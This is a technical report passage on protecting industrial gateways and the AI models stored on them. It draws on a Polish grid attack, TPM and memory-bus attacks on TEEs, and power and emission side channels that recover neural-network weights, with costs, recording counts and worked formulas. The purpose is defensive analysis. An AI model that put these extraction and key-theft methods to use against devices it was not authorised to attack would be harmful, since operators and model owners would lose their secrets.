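Enforced signed updates would have blocked the corrupted file on any RTU560 that supported them, provided the attackers couldn't use the bypass or switch the check off. A farm might still have lost its connection to the grid operator, because every affected farm also had Moxa serial device servers, which can carry that link, and the attackers reset all of those they could reach. Signed updates would not have protected the Moxa servers, the Mikronika RTUs or the Siemens PLCs, because the attackers disabled those devices with ordinary commands.

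The check must also happen before the new firmware replaces the old. Secure boot, which checks software at start-up, would have blocked the corrupted file from running. But without an intact copy of the previous firmware to fall back on, the RTU would not have started, leaving it as useless to the grid operator as one that keeps restarting.

Isolating the administration interfaces would have made the biggest difference. The default passwords would have mattered much less if nobody could have reached the RTUs' and serial servers' login pages from the VPN. The farm's firewall couldn't have been the only thing enforcing this isolation, because the attackers controlled it. A separate maintenance port that engineers connect only during a visit would have protected the interfaces better, but an unstaffed substation would then need a visit for every change.

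Isolation could have blocked the attackers' route to the heating plant in at least three places. The wind farm could have disconnected the router's administration interface from its network, the grid operator could have blocked connections between devices on the private APN, and the heating plant could have closed the WAGO controller's web page to that network. None of these measures requires new hardware security. The second and third would have protected the heating plant more reliably, because the first would have blocked only this farm's router and the attackers had access to about 30 other sites.

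Attestation would probably have changed little. Until 29 December, the attackers mostly logged in with valid passwords and used the devices' normal functions, so the firmware measurements would still have matched the approved values. Once they had corrupted an RTU's firmware, the RTU could no longer start and send evidence. The grid operator would have noticed the missing evidence, but it had already lost contact with the RTU.

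On 8 December, three weeks before the attack, the attackers added a firewall rule called "Microsoft Update" to an operator-screen computer. They probably also switched on SSH on the WAGO controller. Attestation would have revealed these changes only if it had covered the devices' settings and someone had regularly compared them with an approved configuration. Central logging would probably have been a cheaper way to find the changes. Mikronika recovered logs that showed scans and login attempts on 25 December at every site with its RTUs.

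A TEE around a model would not have prevented any of the damage. If the compressor maker's gateway had been at one of these sites and the attackers had logged in as root, the TEE could have kept the weights secret, but the attackers could still have deleted the encrypted model file and the rest of the system. The control room would then have lost its predictions.

The TEE could even have delayed the repair. Before a replacement gateway can run the model, the compressor maker must add the new device's attestation key to its list. The gateway must then get the model key from the maker's server, which it can't do while the site's firewall and cellular router are down. The maker could prepare by registering a spare gateway in advance and giving the plant a way to request the key over another connection.

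Security software stopped part of the campaign at a larger heating plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers. The attackers launched DynoWiper through the company's central Windows administration system. The security software had placed decoy files on the computers and blocked the wiper when it began to change those files. This halted the destruction on more than 100 machines where the wiper was already running. A Linux gateway could use similar software, but many RTUs and serial device servers can't run it.

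### Other attacks on industrial gateways and controllers

Dragos (2026), a company that sells OT monitoring, reports that a group it calls VOLTZITE reached US pipeline operations by breaking into Sierra Wireless AirLink gateways, which are cellular devices like the one used to break in during the Polish attack. The group then moved to engineering workstations, where it copied configuration files and alarm data and investigated which conditions would shut down the process.

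Another group, KAMACITE, scanned industrial devices in the United States from March to July 2025, including AirLink gateways, operator screens, motor drives and meters, apparently to map whole control loops. Dragos found no evidence that it had successfully exploited them, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*.

Public warnings in 2026 have mostly concerned controllers. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with other US agencies, initially covered Rockwell Automation PLCs. In July, the agencies added Schneider Electric and Siemens devices to the list of targets. According to Trend Micro, the attackers look for PLCs exposed to the internet and connect with the same engineering software that technicians use. They change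 the control program and sometimes what operators see on their screens. A model that takes readings from such a PLC could also receive false data, and a TEE can't prevent that.

In August, US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were preparing to target Siemens S7 PLCs with AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). In November, CISA and the FBI warned of attacks on industrial refrigeration controllers (Paganini, 2026, *CISA and the FBI Warn Of Attacks against Industrial Refrigeration Controllers*).

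Less skilled groups have also got in. A December 2025 US advisory, summarised in the Virginia Department of Health's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), describes pro-Russian activists who reached control devices through poorly secured remote-desktop connections. As in Poland, the attackers often used an interface that should not have been open to them.

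### Has anyone stolen a model from an industrial device?

None of these reports describes attackers stealing a model from a gateway or controller. The closest cases are thefts of other technical information. Besides VOLTZITE's thefts, Dragos describes a group called AZURITE that takes network diagrams, alarm data and process information from engineering workstations. In Poland, the attackers downloaded files and emails about control systems and the modernisation of OT networks from cloud accounts.

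The lack of reported model thefts is weak evidence that none have happened, because copying a model is much harder to notice than an attack that stops a turbine or blanks a screen. Even at the Polish heating plant, where a turbine did stop, the staff first assumed that maintenance contractors had made a mistake. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of the other attacks, and the analysis took more than three months. The attackers had wiped or damaged several of the devices that might have held evidence.

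The victim may also be unable to check for theft. If someone copies the compressor maker's weights from a gateway in a customer's plant, the logs belong to the customer, who may itself be the thief. A maker that does discover a theft may prefer not to disclose it.

Another, more reassuring explanation is that few industrial devices yet hold a model worth stealing. It is unclear from the published cases which explanation is right, but attackers in those cases already had enough access to steal a model. Root access on a Mikronika RTU let them delete every file, and on a gateway without a TEE, the same access would let them copy the model's weights from memory.

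## What can be read from memory once the case is open?

The attackers in Poland worked only over networks, but the plant operator in the compressor example can physically open the gateway at any time. According to sigma star's *TPM on embedded systems* (2026), physical attacks matter more for embedded devices than for PCs, because an owner can lock a laptop away, while an embedded device often runs unsupervised in a hostile place. An attacker holding the device will try the easiest ways to get the weights first, and on many gateways those are enough to extract them.

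### Flash chips and debug ports

A gateway keeps its operating system, programs and model file in flash memory, usually a chip soldered to the board or a removable card. An attacker can take out the card or connect wires to the chip and copy everything with an inexpensive reader. Encrypting the model file protects it only if the key is stored somewhere else, such as in the processor's fuses or in a TPM. The gateway also needs secure boot, because an attacker who can write to the flash could otherwise replace the program that decrypts the model with one that also saves a copy.

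Engineers use a serial console and a debug port, such as JTAG, while they develop a gateway, and some manufacturers leave both working in the finished product. The console may offer a command line before Linux starts and asks for a password. The debug port can halt the processor and read its memory and registers. Arm chips have separate settings for debugging the normal and secure worlds. If the manufacturer leaves secure-world debugging on, the port exposes model weights that TrustZone protects from Linux. The manufacturer can burn a fuse that permanently disables the port, but this makes faulty gateways harder to diagnose. It can instead require signed permission to open the port, which gives it another key to protect.

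### The bus to a separate TPM

Many industrial computers store their disk encryption key in a TPM, which releases it when the start-up measurements match the approved values. If the TPM is a separate chip, the key travels to the processor along tracks on the circuit board, often unencrypted.

Moxa, whose serial device servers the attackers in Poland reset, had this problem in some of its industrial computers. An attacker who opened one and recorded the TPM traffic could decrypt the whole disk, according to *CVE-2026-0714* (2026), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. The attack requires extended possession of the device, which rules out a passer-by but not the plant operator. Moxa responded by turning on parameter encryption, a TPM feature that encrypts sensitive values on the bus. In June 2026, it disclosed that the new firmware left out a step, so the encryption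 had no effect (NIST, *CVE-2026-9266*). Asking whether the product encrypts TPM traffic is therefore not enough, and a buyer also has to ask for the corrected firmware.

Parameter encryption, when it works, stops an attacker who eavesdrops on the TPM, but not one who resets it. The TPM's registers are supposed to clear only when the whole computer restarts. Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025), in *Not Discrete Enough*, cleared them on a laptop and a desktop by briefly grounding a reset line or interrupting the TPM's power while their own Linux system kept running. They then sent the TPM the measurements of an approved start-up, and it released the disk key. The attack required less than 10 minutes of physical access and at most $5 of jumper cables, while the cheapest eavesdropping equipment costs about $10.

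The same trick threatens attestation. The TPM would sign the false register values with its genuine key, so the compressor maker's server would receive validly signed evidence of software that the gateway isn't running.

The researchers recommend either a PIN, which nobody is present to enter at an unattended gateway, or a TPM inside the processor. They started their Linux system from a USB stick, and secure boot accepted it because it was signed under Microsoft's certificate for other companies' software. A gateway whose secure boot accepts only the manufacturer's signature should reject such a system, although an attacker might still connect other hardware directly to the TPM.

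A TPM inside the processor has no exposed bus, but it usually saves its state in an ordinary flash chip. The processor encrypts this state, so an attacker can't read it but may be able to copy it and restore the copy later. Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hello Again* on two AMD desktops, where restoring an old flash image reset the count of wrong PINs. Newer computers use flash chips with a counter that should reveal old copies. AMD's processors didn't check that the counter had gone up, so a small circuit on the flash chip's bus could block the increase unnoticed. The researchers found a four-digit Windows PIN in 40 hours instead of 69 days. None of the companies they informed has committed to fixing the underlying flaws, though Microsoft now recommends PINs of at least six digits.

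A gateway without a PIN could still be vulnerable to this. If the compressor maker stores an offline lease's prediction count in such a TPM, the plant could restore last month's copy of the count and use the same allowance again.

### Reading unencrypted memory

The weights are also in the external memory chips while the model runs. These chips keep their contents briefly after losing power, and for longer when they are cold. In a cold-boot attack, an attacker forces a restart and copies what is left. *faulTPM* (2023) notes that this works against encrypted disks however well the computer protects the disk key at start-up, because the key is in memory too. An attacker can also attach probes to the connection between processor and memory and record the weights as they pass. If all of the memory is encrypted, simply copying the data by either method yields only encrypted weights.

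| Route | What the attacker can get | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the flash | Model file, programs, stored keys | Encryption with a key kept outside the flash, plus secure boot |
| Debug port | Memory and registers of the running device | Fuses that disable the port or require a signed permission |
| Listening to a separate TPM | The disk key | Working parameter encryption, or a TPM inside the processor |
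| Resetting a separate TPM | The disk key, false attestation evidence | A TPM inside the processor |
| Copying external memory | Weights, readings and keys in use | Memory encryption, or keeping secrets on the processor chip |

### Equal data, equal ciphertext

Server processors with SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP encrypt their memory, but the encryption is deterministic. The same data written to the same address always produce the same ciphertext until the key changes. The ciphertext differs between addresses because the processor includes the memory address in the calculation.

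In a toy version, the processor calculates 7 × data + 13 × address + 31, where 31 is its secret key, and stores the last two digits. A program writes a valve's condition to address 4, using 0 for healthy and 1 for worn. The last column shows a scheme that also adds 17 for every write so far.

| Write | Data | Stored at address 4 | Same data at address 5 | Address 4 with a write counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
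| 1 | 0 | 83 | 96 | 00 |
| 2 | 0 | 83 | 96 | 17 |
| 3 | 1 | 90 | 03 | 41 |
| 4 | 0 | 83 | 96 | 51 |

Someone watching address 4 can see without the key that the first, second and fourth values are the same. If they also know that the valve was healthy at the first write, they can read 83 at that address as "healthy" from then on. With a few more known cases, they can decode other values there too. The write counter prevents this because the same data never produce a predictable repeat.

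Dictionaries work only where few values are possible. Real processors encrypt 16 bytes at a time, which can hold sixteen 8-bit weights, too many combinations for any dictionary to cover. This method is therefore poorly suited to recovering weights, but it works well on cryptographic keys. To sign a message, a program typically works through a secret number a few bits at a time. For each group of bits, it copies one value from a short public table to a working location, and only the choice of value is secret. If the program handles four bits at a time, the table has 16 values, and a watcher with a dictionary of 16 entries can recover a 256-bit number from 64 copies. Anyone who has that number and the finished signature can calculate the signing key.

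### Why Intel gave up stronger encryption

The first version of SGX, on desktop and laptop processors, used a counter like the one in the last column. It also stored a check value with each piece of data so the processor could detect changes (integrity). Detecting an old copy (freshness) required the counter as well, because an attacker could restore the old data and its old check value together. The processor therefore had to protect the counters with further counters, arranged in a tree whose top stayed on the chip.

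The tree takes up memory, and reading protected data can require several extra reads to check it. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), first published by Intel in 2021, explains that each new level of the tree covers eight times as much memory. Intel wanted to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte for servers, a factor of about 2,000, which would have required four more levels. It dropped the tree instead, leaving only a small delay for encryption.

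According to the paper, the new design provides neither integrity nor freshness against hardware attacks, and it keeps data confidential only from someone who sees the ciphertext once. That protects against someone who pulls out a memory module, but not against someone who leaves a recording circuit in a server for a month and sees the ciphertext change millions of times.

*TME-Box* (2024) describes an optional check value that Intel later added for each 64-byte piece of memory. The check value detects altered data but doesn't bring back the counters, so an attacker can still build dictionaries or carry out a complete replay.

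Early SGX also left memory addresses unencrypted. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could use them to work out what an enclave was doing. Most neural networks read their weights in the same order for every input, so the addresses would reveal little beyond the sizes of the layers. A decision-tree model is more exposed because the branches it reads depend on the sensor readings.

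### BadRAM, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Four attacks published since the end of 2024 exploit these weaknesses, two by making two addresses refer to the same memory location and two by observing the traffic between the processor and memory.

A memory module has a chip that stores its size for the processor to read. The BadRAM attack rewrites this chip so that the module appears larger than it is. Some addresses then have no memory of their own, and the module sends requests for them to locations that already have another address. A hypervisor can use the second address to access a guest's memory without triggering the processor's ownership check. SecurityWeek reports that the equipment for the attack costs $10. Some modules leave the chip unlocked, and AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* warns that on those, software with full control of the system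 could carry out the attack without anyone opening the case. AMD responded by adding a start-up check for duplicate addresses, and Asad and colleagues explain that the attestation report shows whether the processor completed it.

Battering RAM, from some of the same researchers, gets past this kind of check with a memory interposer that passes signals through unchanged at start-up and redirects them later. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of them work, puts the cost below 50 euros and says the attack works on both Intel and AMD servers. On Intel servers, the researchers could freely read and write SGX memory. All enclaves on a processor share one encryption key, so if an attacker moves another enclave's ciphertext to where their own enclave can read it at the same address, the processor decrypts it.

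WireTap passively records the encrypted traffic to DDR4 memory, builds a dictionary from it, and recovers the key that signs a server's SGX attestation reports.

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended this to DDR5, the current generation of server memory, in October 2025. They built their setup for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. Their interposer could monitor only one of at least 16 memory channels, so they also changed the operating system's kernel to place the data they wanted on that channel and to pause the protected program at the right moments. They recovered Intel's attestation key from a single signature. On AMD's Zen 5 servers, they recovered signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine, even though the cryptographic library was written to resist timing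 attacks and the processor's ciphertext hiding was on. Ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading ciphertext, but it doesn't stop a circuit on the memory bus from doing so.

| Attack | Protection broken | Memory | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | SEV-SNP | Modules with a rewritable size record | About $10 | Changes to a guest's memory |
| WireTap (2025) | SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon | DDR4 | About $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
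| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon, SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | Reading and writing SGX memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX and TDX on 5th-generation Xeon, SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key, keys inside an AMD guest |

At these prices, someone who has the server and some patience can attempt these attacks without a well-funded laboratory. The attacker must also control the kernel. That requirement would stop a thief who has only the hardware, but not a plant operator who owns and administers the server.

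### What a stolen attestation key is good for

With the key extracted in TEE.fail, the plant could forge a report for a TDX guest and get the model key on an unprotected server, as the EPYC Milan extraction would allow with SEV-SNP. The Milan flaw affects one old generation of processors, but Chuang and colleagues extracted their key from a current machine that Intel's attestation service rated fully up to date.

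The forged processor report also undermines evidence from a graphics card (GPU). NVIDIA's confidential GPUs produce their own signed reports, but a verifier relies on the protected guest to identify which GPU it is using. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it were their own, and ran GPU work without protection. They did this without breaking the GPU's key, because the forged processor report was enough to make the other computer's GPU look like part of the machine.

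Better protection for the attestation key wouldn't be enough, because the researchers also took an application's private key directly from an SGX enclave. The compressor maker's key release depends on the same kind of private key, which the trusted program creates to receive the model key. If the plant can watch the program use that private key, it may not need to forge an attestation to get the model key.

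### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. Intel (2025) said it would not issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM, because its memory encryption was never meant to provide integrity or freshness against someone with physical access. On 5th-generation Xeon and later processors, it recommends the optional check value against attacks such as Battering RAM. Intel's separate notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), says the newer attack doesn't change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix, saying that SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable.

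This position is consistent, and Intel's engineers had published the limits four years before the attacks. Asad and colleagues think the attacks confirm that the vendors were right to exclude physical access.

Critics reply that many customers buy the technology so that they don't have to trust whoever has the machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEEs as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain services that let strangers join with their own servers, in any location, if the attestation is valid. KU Leuven adds that maintenance staff or a government agency could get at servers even in a data centre.

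Each side is right about a different kind of buyer. A company that rents servers from a large cloud provider can reasonably accept the exclusion. The compressor maker, like the blockchain services, has machines on the premises of the party it distrusts, and the vendors have said plainly that they don't protect it there.

### Vouching for where a machine stands

If memory encryption can't stop someone with physical access, a model owner can try to release the model only to machines in guarded places. Ordinary attestation can't show where a machine is, because it identifies only the software and the processor.

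In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that the organisation in charge of a machine vouch for it. Every processor with SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP or CCA has a unique identifier that appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificates. The organisation reads this identifier once and signs a certificate that contains it. A verifier then checks the attestation report as usual and compares the processor's identifier with the one in the organisation's certificate. A stolen attestation key doesn't defeat the comparison, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds, and the organisation can revoke a certificate when it sells a machine or suspects tampering. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud providers.

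*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) uses a TPM in place of a list of processors. The confidential virtual machine's report must match a second report, signed by a TPM that the cloud provider has certified, and both must come from the same physical machine. The design assumes the data centre is a neutral third party that would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own hardware. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a public register of processors and their locations. Its members visit machines in person, can attach tamper-evident radio tags, and vote on each addition.

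All three depend on someone trustworthy guarding the machine, and none detects that a person has opened the case. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own hardware. An unmanned substation has a fence and perhaps a camera, so a utility that certified a server there would be vouching for security it doesn't provide. If a thief took the server, its identifier would still match the certificate, which would stay valid until the utility noticed the theft and revoked it. The TPM-based design is also vulnerable to the reset attack there, because it uses a separate TPM.

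A utility that trains its own models could still get some use from TEE Anchor. It could certify only the servers in its control centre, send its most valuable models nowhere else, and accept that anything in a substation may be copied. A certificate would also stop someone from passing off an outside server as one of the utility's.

The compressor maker gains less, because the only organisation that could vouch for the server's surroundings is the plant, which is the suspected attacker. The maker's list of approved devices already prevents an unknown device from requesting the model, and neither the list nor a certificate shows what the plant does with an approved device.

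### From servers to gateways

The published attacks apply directly to an on-site server with the same processors and removable memory. If such a server is at a customer's plant, the compressor maker should assume a determined customer can get the model's weights for the price of a laptop.

The four attacks apply less directly to a compact gateway because they all rely on memory modules that can be unplugged. An attacker can then fit an interposer between the module and its socket, or rewrite the module's size record. Many gateways have their memory soldered to the board, and in some the memory chip sits on top of the processor, which leaves almost nothing to probe. Nobody has published an equivalent of TEE.fail for an industrial Arm module.

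But most of these gateways would be easier to attack in another respect, since TrustZone doesn't encrypt external memory. If the weights cross the bus in readable form, an attacker can get them from one recording, without a dictionary, a stolen attestation key or control of the kernel. If the compressor model makes a prediction every minute and its weights don't fit in the processor's cache, a one-minute recording would contain all of them. If they do fit, the attacker may have to record the gateway as it starts up and loads the model, but the plant can restart it at will.

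Soldered memory makes the recording harder, but an attacker with enough skill and the right equipment can still do it. An industrial PC with socketed, unencrypted memory has neither obstacle.

The maker could keep the 2-megabyte compressor model off the memory bus by holding it in on-chip memory, if the chip also has room for the model's intermediate results. The maker would need to choose a processor with enough on-chip memory before designing the gateway, and make sure that the program never copies the weights to external memory when it runs short of space.

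## What do power use, emissions and induced faults give away?

Keeping the compressor maker's model in on-chip memory keeps the weights off the memory bus, but the processor still has to multiply them by the plant's readings. The current drawn by each multiplication depends on the numbers involved. An attacker holding the device can measure this current, or the electromagnetic field it produces, without getting past the TEE's access checks. The attacker can also disturb the chip's power supply to make the chip skip an instruction.

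### How power use reveals a weight

A chip uses more energy to change a bit than to leave it alone. Changing a register from 0111 to 1000 flips all four bits, while changing it to 0110 flips only one. The number of flipped bits is called the Hamming distance. If the register starts at zero, this equals the number of ones in the new value.

A neural network adds up its products one after another:

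**new sum = old sum + weight × input**

The attacker knows the input and can calculate the old sum from the weights recovered so far, so only the current weight is unknown. For every value the weight could have, the attacker predicts how many bits would flip in each recording. The predictions for the right value should rise and fall with the measured power. The correlation coefficient r measures how well they match:

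**r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)**

Here hᵢ is the predicted number of flips in recording i, pᵢ is the measured power, and h̄ and p̄ are their averages. A value near 1 means the two move together, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

As a toy example, suppose the secret weight is 5 and the register starts at zero. The attacker makes four recordings, with inputs of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The products are 5, 15, 25 and 35, which contain 2, 4, 3 and 3 ones in binary.

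| Input | Measured power | Flips if the weight is 3 | Flips if it is 5 | Flips if it is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 13.2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 12.9 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.15** | **0.98** | **0.46** |

The attacker picks 5 and moves on to the next weight. A guess of 10 would have scored equally well, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. This ambiguity mostly affects the first weight in a sum. For later weights, the register already holds the old sum, so the two guesses lead to different patterns.

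An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and the attacker can test each weight separately rather than guessing them all at once, which would be infeasible. Testing the compressor model's 2 million weights this way takes 512 million guesses, which is manageable.

### Why noise calls for more recordings

Everything else on the chip also draws current, and the measuring equipment adds noise of its own. Researchers often begin by testing whether the recordings depend on the data at all. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, use a standard test that compares recordings made with one fixed input (f) with recordings made with random inputs (r):

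**t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r)**

For each set, μ is the average measurement, σ² is the variance and N is the number of recordings. By convention, a t above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak.

If the averages differ by 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the test needs 405,000 recordings in each set to reach 4.5. The number grows with the square of the noise, so doubling the noise raises it to 1.62 million. The same rule holds approximately for the correlation method when the noise is much larger than the signal, although recovering a weight usually takes more recordings than detecting a leak.

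### Weights from NVIDIA Jetson modules

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from two small NVIDIA modules, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. They removed the heat sink and placed a probe between the tiny capacitors beside the chip. They first studied a module whose weights they could change, to learn when each weight affected the signal. They then used correlation to recover the weights. The attacker must know the network's architecture and inputs.

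On the Jetson Nano, the attack recovered 9,564 weights and biases from the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier. Recording took 10 days, and the attack needed at most 20 million recordings. On the newer Orin Nano, a day of recording was enough to recover 316 parameters, all in the first layer. Deeper layers on that module add four 8-bit products in a single step, which leaves 4.3 billion combinations to test instead of 256. An attacker can avoid this by setting three of the four inputs to zero, which is easy in the first layer but harder in deeper ones, where the inputs are the results of earlier layers.

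Calculating each weight from the recordings took five or six minutes. At five minutes each, the compressor model's 2 million weights would take 19 years on one graphics card or about ten weeks on a hundred. The estimate assumes that deeper layers are as easy to attack as the first.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which the compressor maker can't do in a customer's plant.

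In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that larger networks normally use. These circuits multiply one weight by many inputs at once. Earlier attacks treated all but one of these multiplications as noise, while *Kraken* adds their predicted flips together. It recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network, typically with 100,000 to 300,000 recordings. For one weight, combining three moments that depended on it cut this to about 10,000. The attack still relied on chosen inputs, with three of every four set to zero.

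Kraken also reports antenna measurements of a desktop RTX 4090 card running a small language model. The card's radiation could be measured from 100 centimetres away through glass, and signals picked up without a probe on the chip contained traces of the model's weights. These measurements are exploratory, but they suggest that a sensor on the gateway's case would not detect every kind of measurement.

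### The design of a network on Google's Edge TPU

The attacks on weights assume the attacker knows the architecture, meaning the type, size and order of the layers. Other work recovers the architecture. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) distinguished architectures by their emissions and timing, but only among networks the attacker had already studied.

*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) removed that restriction on Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices. The attacker records one prediction by the unknown network, then runs about 5,500 possible first layers on the same device and records each once. The best match reveals the first layer. The attacker keeps that layer fixed, tries every possible second layer, and continues until the recording ends.

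The method got 99.91 percent of the settings right across 18 real networks. A typical error was to identify a layer of 965 nodes as one of 963. Each layer took about three hours, so a 28-layer network would take three and a half days. The attack doesn't recover weights. The attacker must be able to run other models on the device, so a gateway that accepts only signed models would block the attack unless the attacker can get comparable recordings from an identical board.

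| Attack | Device | Access needed | Recordings and time | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano | Probe beside the chip, known architecture and inputs | Up to 20 million; 10 days, plus 1–2 to align them | 9,564 weights and biases |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano | The same, with chosen inputs for most layers | Up to 3 million; 1 day, plus 1 to align them | 316 first-layer parameters |
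| Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe over the chip, known architecture, chosen inputs | Typically 100,000–300,000 | All 288 first-layer weights of a small network |
| TPUXtract | Google Edge TPU | Probe over the chip, ability to run other models | One per candidate; about 3 hours per layer | Architecture only, 99.91% accurate |

Emissions can expose the plant's data as well as the maker's model. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed images that an Edge TPU was processing. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes recovering users' prompts and a language model's answers. If the compressor's gateway had a camera or a chatbot for technicians, a visiting contractor who hid a probe in the cabinet might learn what the camera saw or what the technicians asked.

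### Can an attacker copy a whole model this way?

No published attack has yet recovered every layer of a realistic, trained network from an edge device's power use or emissions. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with BarraCUDA, uses simulations to investigate why.

The researchers first used noise-free measurements of power use. Under those conditions, recovering an AES encryption key takes fewer than ten recordings, but even 150,000 did not give every weight exactly for an image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights. One cause is rounding. Suppose a processor keeps three digits, the running sum is 812, and two candidate weights give products of 0.31 and 0.32. The sum stays at 812 in both cases, so the power use is the same. Another cause is that the numbers vary less in deeper layers, where many are always zero,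 and the method needs variety to tell weights apart.

A thief doesn't need to copy every weight exactly, however. With 5,000 noise-free recordings, the copy was as accurate as the original. An 11-layer network required 20,000 recordings, and 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer one.

Noise made the attack much harder. The researchers estimated the noise in the BarraCUDA measurements and simulated the same noise with 12.24 million recordings. On a trained EfficientNet-B0, the attack got 33.9 percent of the first layer's weights exactly right and 1.74 percent of the second layer's. When they used random weights, as BarraCUDA had, and gave the attack the correct earlier values at every step, it got 85.76 percent of the first layer right. The published success rates therefore probably overstate what an attacker could do to a finished product.

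This is reassuring for a large image model, but less so for the compressor model. Qaiss and colleagues studied models that use 16-bit floating-point numbers, and they think integer models may be easier to attack. The compressor model has 8-bit integer weights, so its sums don't lose small products to rounding. It may also have few layers. The attack works better with realistic inputs, which the plant has, than with random ones. Recovering only some of the layers would still help an attacker, because the researchers needed much less training data to build a copy when they started from the recovered layers.

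Running the model in the secure world on ordinary processor cores suits the compressor in other ways, but it may make the model's power use and emissions easier to measure. BarraCUDA found GPUs difficult to measure partly because many calculations overlap at unpredictable times, whereas simpler processors tend to do them in order.

The maker's best inexpensive protection may again be to limit how fast the gateway answers. Collecting 300,000 recordings takes 25 minutes at 5 milliseconds per prediction, but 208 days at one prediction per minute. A patient plant operator could wait 208 days, but collecting 20 million recordings at that rate would take 38 years.

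### Masking, shuffling and spare weights

Masking splits each secret number into random parts. To store 37, a device could pick 61 at random and store 61 and 76. They add up to 137, and the last two digits give the secret. Each part looks random by itself, so the power used to process it doesn't reveal the secret. An attacker can still combine measurements of both parts, but noise then increases the number of recordings the attacker needs much more steeply than it would without masking.

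Multiplying and adding work well on the separate parts of a number, but ReLU doesn't, because neither part shows whether the full number is negative. Protecting these steps takes extra circuits and time. Oesch and colleagues cite masked designs for custom hardware whose area-delay product (the circuit's size multiplied by its running time) was 4.7 to 5.4 times that of the unprotected version. For microcontrollers, a survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review describes masking as too demanding to be practical.

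Shuffling adds less overhead. The device calculates the products in a different random order each time, so the attacker doesn't know which moment in a recording corresponds to which weight. In the simplest case, shuffling 64 products makes the correlation 64 times weaker, so the attack needs about 4,096 times as many recordings. But choosing the order also uses power, and Oesch and colleagues point to two attacks that recovered the order from the recordings, which removes the benefit. The random-number generator and the shuffling code therefore need protection too.

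Neither method is easy to add to an accelerator after purchase. *No TPU Left Behind* offers a defence that needs no changes to the Edge TPU's hardware or firmware. The model's owner trains several versions of each layer that work equally well, and the device picks one version of each layer at random for every prediction. Ten layers with three versions each give 59,049 possible networks. Training pushes the versions apart so that their emissions differ. For convolutional layers, the chip can't select weights while it runs, so it computes every version in random order and keeps one result.

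This needs memory and time in proportion to the number of versions. In the strongest setting, accuracy changed by less than 1 percent, and the t-test no longer detected a leak in most of the network. Passing that test doesn't prove that the weights are safe from an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. Oesch and colleagues ask for defences to be tested against such an attacker.

### Reordering a layer with two neurons

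Oesch and colleagues discuss a way to change a model's weights without changing its answers. It reorders the neurons in a layer and rearranges the next layer's weights to match. With ReLU, multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and the next layer can divide by that number to cancel the change.

For a layer with weights W and bias b, followed by a layer with weights V, the new values are:

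**W′ = DPW, b′ = DPb, V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹**

P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, Pᵀ reverses the reordering, and D contains the positive scaling factors.

Take two neurons, A and B, and the input (3, 1). Neuron A has weights (2, −1) and bias 1, so it outputs 6 − 1 + 1 = 6. Neuron B has weights (1, 2) and bias −1, so it outputs 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The device swaps them, doubles B and triples A:

| Neuron | Weights | Bias | Output | Weight in the next layer | Contribution |
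|---|---|---|---|---|---|
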